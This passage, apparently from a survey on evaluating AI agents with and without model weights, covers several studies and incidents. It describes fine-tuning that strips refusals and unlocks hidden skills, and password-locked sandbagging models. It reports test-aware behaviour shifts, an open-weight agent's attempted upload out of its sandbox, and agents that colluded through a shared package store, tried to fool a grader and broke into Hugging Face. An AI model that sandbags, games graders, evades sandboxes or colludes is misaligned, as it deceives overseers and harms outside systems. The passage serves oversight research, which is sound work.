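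Gradients might matter more for a defence that survives every black-box attack, since the tester then can't tell whether the defence is strong or the attacks were weak. Most defences haven't reached that point. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that 14 of 37 papers on attacks use automated optimisation, six with gradients and eight without, and that researchers still test defences mainly against fixed templates. An outside tester could learn a great deal about those defences by running adaptive attacks with many queries before needing the weights.

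## Altering the model to expose what it can do

When a search for inputs that trigger harmful behaviour finds nothing, the model may be incapable of the behaviour, or the search may have been poor. Someone who can alter the model can also check by training it a little more, or changing its activations while it runs, to see whether the behaviour appears. Researchers call such changes tampering. They use the term elicitation when the aim is to get the best performance a model is capable of.

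### What a small change proves

Suppose the server agent fails all 80 exercises in a hacking test. An evaluator trains it on a worked solution to one of them, and it then solves 40. The agent couldn't have learned the skills for 39 other exercises from one solution, so it probably had most of those skills already, and something such as safety training kept it from using them.

The argument gets weaker as the training gets longer, because training also teaches:

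gain after training = ability unlocked + ability taught

The evaluator can measure only the total. Short training keeps the second term small, but not necessarily at zero.

Even if the whole gain comes from unlocked ability, it was measured in the altered model. It shows that anyone who can make the same change could have an agent that hacks, which matters if the weights are public or stolen, or if the developer lets customers fine-tune. It doesn't show that some prompt would get the released agent to hack, and it is even weaker evidence that the agent would hack unasked. Many of the failures in earlier sections raise the question of what an agent will do unasked. For example, nobody doubted that Mythos 5 could upload a package to PyPI, and the investigators wanted to know why it did.

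### Recovering knowledge that training had suppressed

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) justifies tampering by analogy with engineering, where people test a structure under heavier loads than they expect it to carry. Searching for prompts that make a model misbehave gives only a lower limit on how badly it can behave, while a harsher test such as tampering might come closer to an upper limit.

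The researchers applied eight "unlearning" methods, which are training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case biology that could be misused, to a small Llama 3 model. They then attacked 65 unlearned models with five methods that search for prompts, some guided by gradients, and six that tamper with the model. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions for the best model from each of several unlearning methods. Guessing would score about 25%.

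| Unlearning method | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Most of the knowledge was still there. The last method held up best, but it left the model barely able to write fluently. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and on 60 when compared with private prompt attacks from AISI. None of the fine-tuning took more than 16 steps or 128 examples.

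The examples in the strongest attacks were biology papers, so the models may have learned some biology from them. But no tampering attack got the original model above 71%, which suggests that so little training teaches almost nothing. (The original model also had less to learn, since it already knew much of the material.)

Tampering can reveal a capability without showing whether any prompt could elicit it. In the row for representation rerouting, the best tampering attack recovered 40 points, while the best prompt attack recovered two. An undiscovered prompt may recover the rest, or the block may hold against every prompt. If it holds, 66% greatly overstates what a user could get out of the unaltered model. Che and colleagues found that tampering results helped somewhat to predict the success of the most successful prompt attack. Adding them to a prediction based on other prompt attacks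 raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83.

These results come from one family of eight-billion-parameter models answering questions. An agent's ability to carry out a long task may be harder to recover than a fact.

### Models that hide their abilities

A model sandbags when it deliberately does badly on a test. This is itself an agent failure, because it deceives the evaluator. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team prepared five models and another had to work out which were hiding an ability.

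Two of the five models hid some of their ability. Cedar, built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, imitated a much weaker model on most tests unless its input contained a password. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises in which it used tools, and its password was the indentation of the tool list. It did badly when the list was indented by the usual four spaces and worked properly with two. The other three models performed at their full ability, but the first team had given two of them strange habits, such as using double negatives, to set off false alarms. The third, Yew, was a small model padded to look like a bigger one.

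The investigators had the weights throughout. For the first 160 person-hours, however, the rules barred them from training the models or using gradients, and they classified only one model of the five correctly. They accused all three honest models and declared Cedar the only one fit to deploy. A second phase gave them another 80 person-hours and allowed training, and they got two right. The methods compare as follows, including some results that the researchers obtained only after the game:

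| Method | Access it needs | Results on Cedar and Oak | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Queries | Nothing suspicious in Cedar, some suspicion of Oak | Frequent, even for Yew |
| Trying many prompts | Queries | Cedar improved less than Yew, and Oak gained 8 points | Unrelated prompts also improved honest models |
| Deception probes | Activations | High scores for Cedar, no use on Oak | Set off by double negatives |
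| Training on one example of the same task | Fine-tuning | Full performance from both | Gains of about 10 points in honest models on some tasks |
| Training on examples of other tasks | Fine-tuning | Large gains for Cedar, almost none for Oak | An honest model also gained 10 points |
| Training not to refuse | Fine-tuning | No gain from either | None, as scores mostly fell |

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. These probes had learned to distinguish a model instructed to be honest from one instructed to lie. They gave a clear and correct signal on Cedar, but the investigators didn't trust it enough to act on it. The first team had expected probes to work poorly on agents, since an agent can fail at a hacking exercise without saying anything false.

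Training did catch Cedar, and the investigators raised their estimate of the chance that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. With Oak, access to training made their estimate less accurate. They had correctly suspected Oak in the first phase, but after training it on other tasks and seeing no improvement, they lowered their estimate from 93% to 49%. They ran out of time before they could train it on the tasks with tools.

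After the game, the researchers trained Oak on one example of a hacking exercise, and its score rose by about 35 points. The password raised it by only 13. By the equation above, about 13 points of the gain were hidden ability, and the training had added the other 22. An evaluator who attributed the whole gain to deception would have overestimated the hidden ability almost threefold. Tic-tac-toe was a more extreme case because the opponent always played the same way, so models could win nearly every game by copying the moves in the example.

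Training a model on an example is an excellent way to find out how well it can hack, because this brought out all the ability that the two sandbagging models were hiding. It is much less useful for showing that a model was being deceptive, because honest models also improve with this training.

Cedar and Oak had learned to underperform by reflex, which may make them easier to unlock than a model that reasons about when to underperform. Such a model might perform well in training and go back to sandbagging elsewhere. The method also needs a correct solution to train on, which may not exist for an open-ended agent task.

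### Removing refusals

Fine-tuning also weakens a model's trained refusals. Che and colleagues cite earlier work that jailbroke GPT-3.5 by fine-tuning it on 10 examples, and their own tampering worked on every safety-trained model they tested. *TamperBench* (2026) combines many such attacks and defences against them in one test suite. It measures general ability as well as refusals, which is sensible because a model that complies with every request poses little threat if it has lost its general ability.

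Whether a model refuses requests in chat is only loosely related to what it can do as an agent with tools. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested both at OpenAI while preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, they assumed an attacker with expertise and a budget in the millions of dollars, and used reinforcement learning to make the model as dangerous as they could.

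Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought refusals close to zero without harming its general abilities. On one set of long-form biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model did better than human experts.

The researchers gave the model a terminal and a web browser and trained it on 264 hacking exercises. Its score on the hardest exercises rose slightly, but within the margin of error. On simulated networks, where an agent has to chain many steps, neither the original nor the trained model solved anything without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so training could not improve its results by removing refusals. It failed because it mismanaged its time, mishandled its tools and gave up on good approaches too early. The browser hardly helped. The trained model didn't try to use it 74% of the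 time and found something useful with it only 4% of the time.

In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI concludes that even this training did not bring the model to "High" capability, its threshold for serious risk, in either biology or hacking. A failed attempt to raise an ability is some evidence that the model lacks it, but a weak attempt gives only weak evidence. Wallace and colleagues used simple scaffolds and think better ones might have helped. Outsiders could not match their training methods or budget, though they could remove the model's refusals for far less money.

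Evaluators looking for agent failures want an agent that doesn't refuse mainly so they can see how it behaves during the rest of the task. If the agent declines a hacking exercise at the first step, they never see whether it would stay within the permitted targets. A developer can solve this without sharing weights by supplying a version that doesn't refuse, as OpenAI did for METR.

### Emergent misalignment and hosted fine-tuning

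Fine-tuning has also exposed an unexpected failure. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to answer harmless questions by saying that AI should enslave humans, praising Nazi ideology and giving dangerous advice. On a selected set of questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate for fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was about 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

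In control experiments, training on secure code did not produce the misalignment, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a security lesson. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly add a security hole to a user's program. In another experiment, the misalignment appeared only when the user's message contained a trigger.

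OpenAI has not released the weights of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, so outsiders can fine-tune these models only through its hosted service. Customers upload examples, OpenAI runs the training, and customers can then query the resulting model. Betley and colleagues did not work for OpenAI, so they made their central discovery without access to weights. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 through the service to create a misaligned "teacher", and found that other models could become misaligned by training on number sequences the teacher had written.

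Hosted fine-tuning was enough to find this failure, but explaining it required access to the model's internals. To study how the effect develops, Betley and colleagues trained copies of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and tested them every ten steps. After about 40 steps, models trained on insecure code began to diverge from models trained on secure code in the probability they assigned to misaligned answers. Betley and colleagues also reproduced the effect in a base model, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, so that training is not a necessary cause. Other groups have since found directions in models' activations that control the misalignment, and have reduced it by suppressing them.

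Hosted fine-tuning is therefore a useful middle level of access. It would also allow the one-example training that unlocked Cedar and Oak, because that training requires only a worked solution and a way to score the answers. But the provider chooses which models and training methods to offer, sees the training data and can reject it. The provider also has good reason to block an evaluator from stripping out refusals. Customers get no activations, which rules out probes and steering.

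Emergent misalignment is a risk for companies that fine-tune a model to build their own agent, not a failure of GPT-4o as OpenAI released it. Most of the tests, however, were chat questions. The closest to an agent test was a benchmark of decisions in social situations, on which the models fine-tuned on insecure code behaved markedly differently from the controls.

If training on one narrow task can produce a model that lies and threatens, an evaluator who fine-tunes an agent and then finds that it lies can't conclude that the original had a hidden tendency to lie. Not all fine-tuning has this side effect, though. Models that Betley and colleagues trained only to stop refusing harmful requests complied with them but did not become broadly misaligned.

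### Steering a model away from suspecting a test

An evaluator may want to know how an agent behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested, but this is becoming difficult to find out for the newest models. Anthropic's reviews of its automated audits found that Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test, and let this shape a choice, in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites these figures and criticizes Anthropic for giving little idea of how, or how much, the awareness changes what the model does. Oversight is also getting harder because several of the properties that help monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, according to pre-release tests reported in UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

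Steering offers a way to measure the effect. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, describe a common version of it. They took 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt said that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They ran the model on both, subtracted the second activation from the first, and averaged the differences. Scaled to a length of 1, the result is a direction, v. While the model runs, the software then computes

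new activation = old activation + α · m · v

where m is the typical length of an activation at that layer and α is the strength, which the researcher chooses. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and averaged (1, 3) for real users and (4, 3) for evaluators. The difference is (−3, 0), so v is (−1, 0). With α · m set to 2, an activation of (4, 1) becomes (2, 1), which is closer to what the model would compute for a real user. A negative α pushes it the other way.

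Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, went further and measured how steering affected harmful behaviour. They began with 2,587 pairs of harmful requests that were identical except that one mentioned a plausible website and the other an obviously fake one, such as an address containing "mock". A language model marked passages in the target model's reasoning that discussed whether the user was running a test, and passages that dealt only with the task.

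They then averaged the activations over each marked passage and trained a probe to separate the two kinds, which it did with an accuracy of 93% to 95% on new examples. The probe's weights supplied the direction. Instead of adding the direction to the activations on each run, they built it into the model. They picked out the 800 rows of weights that pointed most nearly the same way and added a multiple of the direction to each:

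new row = old row + α · (probe's direction for "aware")

A positive α made the model more likely to write about being tested, and a negative α made it less likely. On requests from the same collection that they had held back, the share of answers whose reasoning showed awareness changed as follows:

| Model | Unaltered | Steered away from awareness | Steered towards awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 17.7% | 0.8% | 57.9% |
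| Qwen3-32B | 22.9% | 6.2% | 44.7% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.7% | 0.9% | 27.9% |

The same edits worked on an unrelated set of harmful requests, where steering away from awareness reduced it to zero in all three models. The whole project ran on one machine with four high-end chips, which many university groups could afford.

Compliance with harmful requests did not change significantly on either of these sets, but it did on a third set, which consisted of one-turn tasks that called for tools. Steering Qwen3 away from awareness doubled how often it carried out harmful tasks involving realistic data. If the steering worked as intended, an ordinary evaluation would have made the model look safer than it is. But steering towards awareness also made models more likely to carry out harmful tasks with obviously fake data, and it had the same effect on some of them in realistic tasks.

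Test awareness can therefore make a model behave better or worse. In the incident that Järviniemi and colleagues investigated, Mythos 5 attacked real people while reasoning that they were simulated. An evaluator can't assume that a model behaves better when it suspects a test, and so can't correct for suspicion without measuring its effect.

Another limitation is that Abdelnabi and Salem counted only awareness that the models put into words. A model that has stopped mentioning tests may still represent the situation as a test. Heidari and colleagues compared six models' internal signal of being tested with what the models wrote, prompt by prompt, and found almost no relation. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in most of the models it was no stronger than for a random direction.

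### Does steering reveal behaviour or create it?

Critics of steering object that it puts the model into a state that no input would produce. They argue that a harmful action under steering may therefore result from the steering itself and provide no evidence about the released model.

Good evidence supports the objection. Steering breaks models at high strengths, and Heidari and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B sometimes returned empty answers. Milder steering may also change more than intended. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested a direction meant to stop a model from agreeing with users' mistakes, and found that it also made the model agree less with true statements. The model represented the two kinds of agreement differently, but the steering direction affected both equally. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), features related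 to flattery raised a model's test awareness about as much as features related to scheming did. In AuditBench, steering towards honesty produced false confessions.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the effect of steering Qwen3-30B-Thinking both toward and away from test awareness. Unaltered, the model scored 33.2% on the paper's measure of self-preservation. Steering meant to suppress test awareness lowered the score to 22.4%, and steering meant to increase it lowered the score to 27.0%. If test awareness were what mattered, opposite changes should have had opposite effects. The model's results vary a lot, so this may be noise, or any disturbance of this size may lower the score. Had the researchers only tried to suppress test awareness, they might have concluded that it makes the model more self-preserving.

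Defenders can reply that researchers should address the objection by adding controls rather than giving up steering. A researcher can compare the chosen direction with random directions of the same size, use the weakest setting that has an effect, and check that the model still does ordinary work properly. If the harmful behaviour appears only with the intended direction and grows steadily with its strength, the nerve-twitch explanation becomes much less plausible. It remains possible, though, because a specific direction can also change something unintended, as the sycophancy direction did.

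Behaviour that appears under steering is best treated as a lead until a researcher finds an ordinary input that produces it in the unaltered model. For Qwen3, that would mean finding harmful tasks realistic enough that the model doesn't classify them as tests. Anyone who can query the model can run this check, but steering gives researchers a reason to look and some idea of where to look.

Prompts can also do some of what steering does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that tends to output a marker when a situation looks like an evaluation. Telling the model that it was not in an evaluation cut the marker's rate almost to zero, and steering vectors had less effect. But telling the model that it was in deployment worked much less well.

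An outsider has used a prompt in a similar way on a closed agent. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Still, it directly measures what cheema asked Anthropic for, and it didn't require weights.

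Evaluators can make a model suspect a test more easily than they can convince it that there is no test. A capable model may not believe a statement that nobody is testing it, and may even become more suspicious, since real users seldom say so. Steering adds no text for the model to notice, which is probably the best argument for having weights in this kind of work. That advantage may not last. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera, 2025) fine-tuned seven models to report when someone was steering them, and the best detected it 95.5% of the time with no false alarms. But the models had to be trained to do this, and afterwards steering affected them more than before, so an evaluator could still use it on them.

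Outsiders can't steer the models whose test awareness causes the most trouble. The self-preservation researchers could not steer Claude Haiku 4.5, a closed model, so they could not tell whether test awareness had distorted its score. They could not steer DeepSeek-R1 either, presumably because of its size, even though its weights are public.

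## Running an open-weight model without a provider

Having the weights can also help researchers who don't look inside the model or change it. If they run the model on their own machines, no company decides what they can send, what they get back or how often they can query it. The biggest gain in AuditBench came from this control, not from reading internals. Running the model themselves also affects how many runs researchers can watch, which matters a lot when a failure is rare.

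### What a provider controls

A hosted model can change from one week to the next. The provider may update it, rewrite the hidden instructions that go with it, or retire it, and a researcher who recorded a failure in June may be unable to reproduce it in September. A downloaded file of weights stays the same. (Some providers offer dated versions, which solve most of this problem until the provider withdraws them.)

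Researchers who host a model themselves can read its full chain of thought as ordinary text. Hosted services are increasingly restricting access to reasoning because competitors can train their own models on it. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) describes OpenAI's latest measures. Attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. If a customer edits an earlier message, OpenAI also drops the reasoning that came after it.

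That last rule is a problem for resampling. A customer can still edit a tool result and run the agent again, but the model will also have lost its earlier reasoning. The experiment then changes two things at once, so the researcher can't tell which one mattered. With the weights, a researcher can cut the text anywhere, even halfway through a command, change one word and continue. The researcher can also log everything, including the probability of each token the model chose.

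Self-hosting also removes the filters that providers run outside the model. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, complains that Claude Fable 5 wouldn't proofread his article about a cyberattack and switched him to a weaker model. A self-hosted model still has whatever refusals its developer trained into it, but no provider can block a request before it reaches the model or close the researcher's account.

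METR has received some of this from providers, but researchers with the weights don't have to ask.

### How many runs a rare failure takes

Suppose an agent fails with probability p each time the software calls the model, and the calls are independent. Then

P(at least one failure in n calls) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. A failure that happens once in 100,000 calls therefore takes about 300,000 calls to see.

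| Failure rate | Calls for a 95% chance of seeing it | Time at 10,000 calls a day | Time at 10 million calls a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 43 minutes | 18 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 7 hours | 3 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 30 days | 5 hours |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 8 years | 3 weeks |

The third column might describe a small research group and the last one a busy commercial service. A company with heavy traffic handles more than 300,000 calls in a morning, so it is much better placed to notice rare failures than an outsider with the weights, provided that it keeps logs and searches them.

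Conversely, if a researcher makes n calls and sees no failure, the true failure rate is probably below 3 ÷ n. After 10,000 calls without a failure, the rate could still be as high as about one in 3,300. These estimates assume that the tests include the situations in which the agent fails. If an agent fails only when the disk is full, more calls won't reveal the failure unless a test includes a full disk.

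Confirming the cause of a failure takes far more calls than noticing the failure. Suppose a researcher suspects a certain instruction doubles the failure rate, from one in 200,000 calls to one in 100,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, the researcher needs about 4.7 million calls with the instruction and another 4.7 million without it.

Restarting from a chosen point offers a way around this, since

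p = P(reaching the point) × P(failure after the point)

If an agent starts writing a network command in one call out of 1,000, and one in 100 of those commands connects somewhere it shouldn't, the failure occurs in one call out of 100,000. A researcher who always restarts from the half-written command needs only about 300 runs to see it. But those runs measure only how often the failure follows once the agent has started the command. The failure can look common in them and still almost never happen in normal use, because the agent so rarely starts such a command on its own.

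### What 300,000 calls cost

A hosted service charges by the token, while a machine costs money by the hour whether or not anyone is using it. Self-hosting is cheaper when

hourly cost of the machine ÷ millions of tokens it processes per hour < hosted price per million tokens

Prices vary widely between models and services, so the figures here are round numbers for illustration. If each call uses 10,000 tokens, 300,000 calls use 3 billion. At a hosted price of $0.50 per million tokens, those calls cost $1,500. A rented machine that costs $10 an hour and processes 5,000 tokens a second would finish them in about a week, for roughly $1,700. If the machine sits idle half the time, the bill doubles. The 9.4 million calls needed to test the suspected instruction would cost around $50,000, either at the hosted price or on a rented machine that is never idle.

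On these assumptions, the two options cost about the same, and the main reason to self-host is control. The model's design can change that comparison, though. Herranz's *Qwen3.8 Flash and the New Economics of Sovereign AI* describes Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as a mixture-of-experts model with 6 billion active parameters, meaning it uses only 6 billion of its weights for each token. Each token therefore takes little computation, but the machine still needs enough memory for all the weights.

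### A blocked upload to Beijing

The best-known recent case of outsiders finding a rare failure in an open-weight agent involved Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. On October 26, 2026, Cohere, a Canadian company that builds its own language models, published *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*. Cohere had been running the model through a Microsoft benchmark in which agents do a security analyst's work. One task was to write a rule that detects malicious downloads.

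The model wrote in its reasoning that it would make no tool calls. According to Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, it then looked through a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had, and read the network settings. Next, it tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage bucket in Beijing and checked whether the upload had worked. The upload failed because Cohere's sandbox had no connection to the outside. The model had tried to send only the test string, not the information it had just gathered about the machine.

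Cohere put the rate at fewer than one call in 100,000, but noted that a service handling 10 million agent turns a week could still produce up to 100 such calls. When its researchers ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule.

The single clean rerun is weak evidence about how often the failure occurs. With 95% confidence, it rules out only failure rates above 95% on that prompt. The behaviour might be extremely rare on every prompt, or fairly common on this one and absent elsewhere, which would be a different problem. About 300 reruns without an upload would have shown that the rate on this prompt was probably below 1%.

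To look for the trigger, Cohere gave the model the start of the command it had written and had it complete the line hundreds of times. Between 23% and 36% of the completions pointed to the internal address that gives cloud servers their temporary access keys. When Cohere then added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions with a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share with a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%.

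These tests restart the model from a half-written command, so they measure only the second factor in the formula above. Franzen (2026), in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*, likewise objects that the tests don't establish how often the model would attempt such connections without the cues. The jump from 0.5% to 23% also looks less alarming given that the model wrote 23 times as many addresses. About half of the increase in suspicious ones would have happened even if its choice of addresses had stayed the same.

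### Training quirk or backdoor?

Cohere said it couldn't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) reports that researchers TechCrunch cited thought a training quirk was more likely than espionage. Adam Karvonen, who led the work on activation oracles and is one of the sceptics Franzen quotes, also guessed that it was a training artifact.

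Сизов (2026) explains in *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* how such a quirk could arise. Companies train agents in thousands of simulated work environments and reward them for finishing tasks. If Alibaba's environments regularly saved files to Alibaba's cloud storage, the model could have learned to save files there by default. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang told TechCrunch that the company had seen its own models try very creative ways to leave their sandboxes.

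Several details fit this explanation. *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that of the 64 addresses the model produced in the material Cohere released, some belonged to Amazon or Microsoft and some were placeholders. The security company Check Point replayed the model three days after Cohere's post and also found varied destinations, according to *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026). A backdoor built to collect data would presumably use an address its owner controlled. When Franzen's outlet, VentureBeat, queried the bucket, Alibaba's service replied that no such bucket existed, though it might have existed during the test. The test string could also have been an attacker's first check that the route was open, but nobody has produced evidence for that.

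Other critics argued that the model was just testing its detection rule. This is harder to accept, because the rule was meant to catch a download followed by the execution of a script, and the model attempted an upload.

Cohere has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells models to governments. Openflows' *Cohere Releases Powerful Open-Source Model as Secure Alternative* reports that in May 2026 Cohere had released its most capable model as a secure alternative to the concentration of open-source AI in China. A more serious weakness is that Cohere didn't publish results for Llama, gpt-oss, DeepSeek or its own models under the same conditions, so nobody can say whether Qwen is unusual.

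Alibaba was not immediately available for comment when the news broke, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026), and Cornelißen reports that the company had not answered questions from VentureBeat and The Register. The security firm Zenity Labs later studied the findings and concluded that the cause was a benign training artifact. Owen (2026), in *What Cohere's Qwen egress finding means for self-hosters*, notes that this is Zenity's opinion and that the cause remains unproven.

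### What the weights contributed

Cohere noticed the attempted upload because it logged blocked connections. The model's reasoning would have suggested that no upload was coming, since the model had just written that it would use no tools. A customer of a hosted model could log the same attempt without the weights by running the scaffold in the same kind of sandbox. Having the weights made it practical to isolate the whole setup and run a very large number of calls without anyone's permission.

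The open weights helped more with checking the claim. After developers asked for more evidence, Cohere released a trace of the incident, the exact token numbers and a script for reproducing the completions. Check Point could run its replays within days, and Alibaba could not stop it or quietly change the model first. When an outsider reports a one-in-100,000 failure in a closed model, others can check it only if the provider leaves the model unchanged for long enough.

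Even so, the evidence Cohere released is thin. Cornelißen objects that it consists of a single trace, which ends before the result of the upload, and that the script only continues the text from just before the address, without running anything.

Anyone with the weights could also run a test that needs no sampling, by feeding the recorded tokens back through the model and reading the probability it gave each one. If one very unlikely token came early and everything after it was likely, a single unlucky draw probably sent the run off course. If the improbability was spread over many tokens, the failure would need another explanation. A hosted service could support this test by returning probabilities for text the customer supplies.

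So far the weights have not explained why the model did it. No analysis of its activations during the upload appears to have been published by early December 2026, and the August study of unplanted behaviour gives little reason to expect much from one. Alibaba's records of the model's training environments would be more useful, because they could show whether the model had practised saving files to such buckets, but they don't come with the weights. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, which covers the earlier Qwen 3, gives the company zero for disclosing how it acquires training data. Owen quotes Cohere itself warning companies that "running it yourself just moves the black box inside your firewall".

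### GLM-5.2 and the Hugging Face logs

Weights can also help when they belong to a model that wasn't involved in the failure. In July 2026, Hugging Face needed to work out from its logs what an intruder had done in its systems. The intruder was a group of agents running on OpenAI's models, but Hugging Face didn't yet know who was responsible. Willison reports that it first tried leading hosted models. The analysis meant submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker.

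Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines. According to the company's disclosure, as quoted by foo12bar in an online discussion of the incident, a second benefit was that neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in it left Hugging Face's environment. Hugging Face therefore didn't have to send already compromised credentials to another company.

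Hugging Face never had the weights of the models that attacked it, and it didn't need them to read the logs. Yin and colleagues also worked without their targets' weights when they trained a small open model to attack closed agents. In both cases, the investigators used an open-weight model as a capable assistant without needing a provider's approval.

The size of the benefit is unclear because nobody compared GLM-5.2's analysis with what a stronger hosted model would have produced if its filters had allowed the work. The filters were also a policy that a provider could lift for investigators it has checked. But approval may be too slow to help when an incident begins on a weekend, as this one did.

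### Where self-hosting falls short

The strongest open models need expensive servers, which many researchers would have to rent. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, the most capable model that runs on a consumer machine is Qwen3.8-27B, which is comparable to GPT-5.6 Luna on an average of benchmarks. It is a good model, but not the kind that carries out day-long hacking attempts.

People often fit a large model into less memory by using quantised copies, which store each weight with fewer digits. Cornelißen mentions that many such copies of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next are circulating. This rounding shifts the model's probabilities slightly. The shift may not matter for a failure that happens in one run out of five, but it could easily double or halve a rate of one in 100,000, and a researcher would need millions of calls to detect the change.

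A self-hosted model also differs from the product a company sells under the same name. The company adds instructions, tools, filters and scaffold, any of which may prevent or cause a failure. The researcher's setup can introduce faults too. Cornelißen relays a report in The Register that the Qwen model's reasoning referred to an earlier conversation that never took place. A model might invent such a conversation by itself, but a mistake in the markers that separate speakers' turns can also confuse it about what has been said. The token numbers Cohere released should let others check for such a mistake.

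Findings from open models carry over poorly to closed ones. If the Qwen upload came from habits the model learned in Alibaba's training environments, researchers can't use its rate to estimate how often Claude or GPT models do something similar, because their developers used other environments. Researchers can still learn from it what to look for, such as connections to the developer's own servers that the task doesn't require. But to find out whether a closed agent makes such connections once in 100,000 calls, they would still have to make about 300,000 calls to that agent, at the provider's price and under its rules.

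## What investigators found from transcripts and staff, without weights

An outsider looking for a rare failure in a closed agent can make 300,000 calls or ask the developer for records of what its agents have already done. METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research got such records after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days at OpenAI's offices, where the investigators read transcripts and questioned nine of the company's researchers. They did not have access to the weights of the models involved.

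### How 700 agents came to attack Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a secret text called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in early July, each in its own isolated sandbox. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an internal research model OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

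Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified vulnerability. All the agents could install software from the same internal package store. Agents with impossible tasks searched the store for a way to cheat and noticed traces of other agents there. On July 8 they began leaving each other messages. About 1,200 agents eventually used the store as a message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files.

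Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They could have submitted it and passed. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would read their transcripts and fail anyone who got the flag by a route other than the intended one. They spent most of the next few days trying to fool this grader, though OpenAI's version of the test didn't have one. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and about 700 agents took part. They hoped that Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scoring worked.

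Nobody could have worked out what happened from the weights alone, because it depended on a shared store, a false belief about grading and the presence of hundreds of other agents.

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, and its figures support the impossible-task explanation. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Reasoning time could be part of the cause, though. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when they were allowed to reason for longer, and an agent that can't solve its task presumably reasons for longer.

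### What the agents wrote about their reasons

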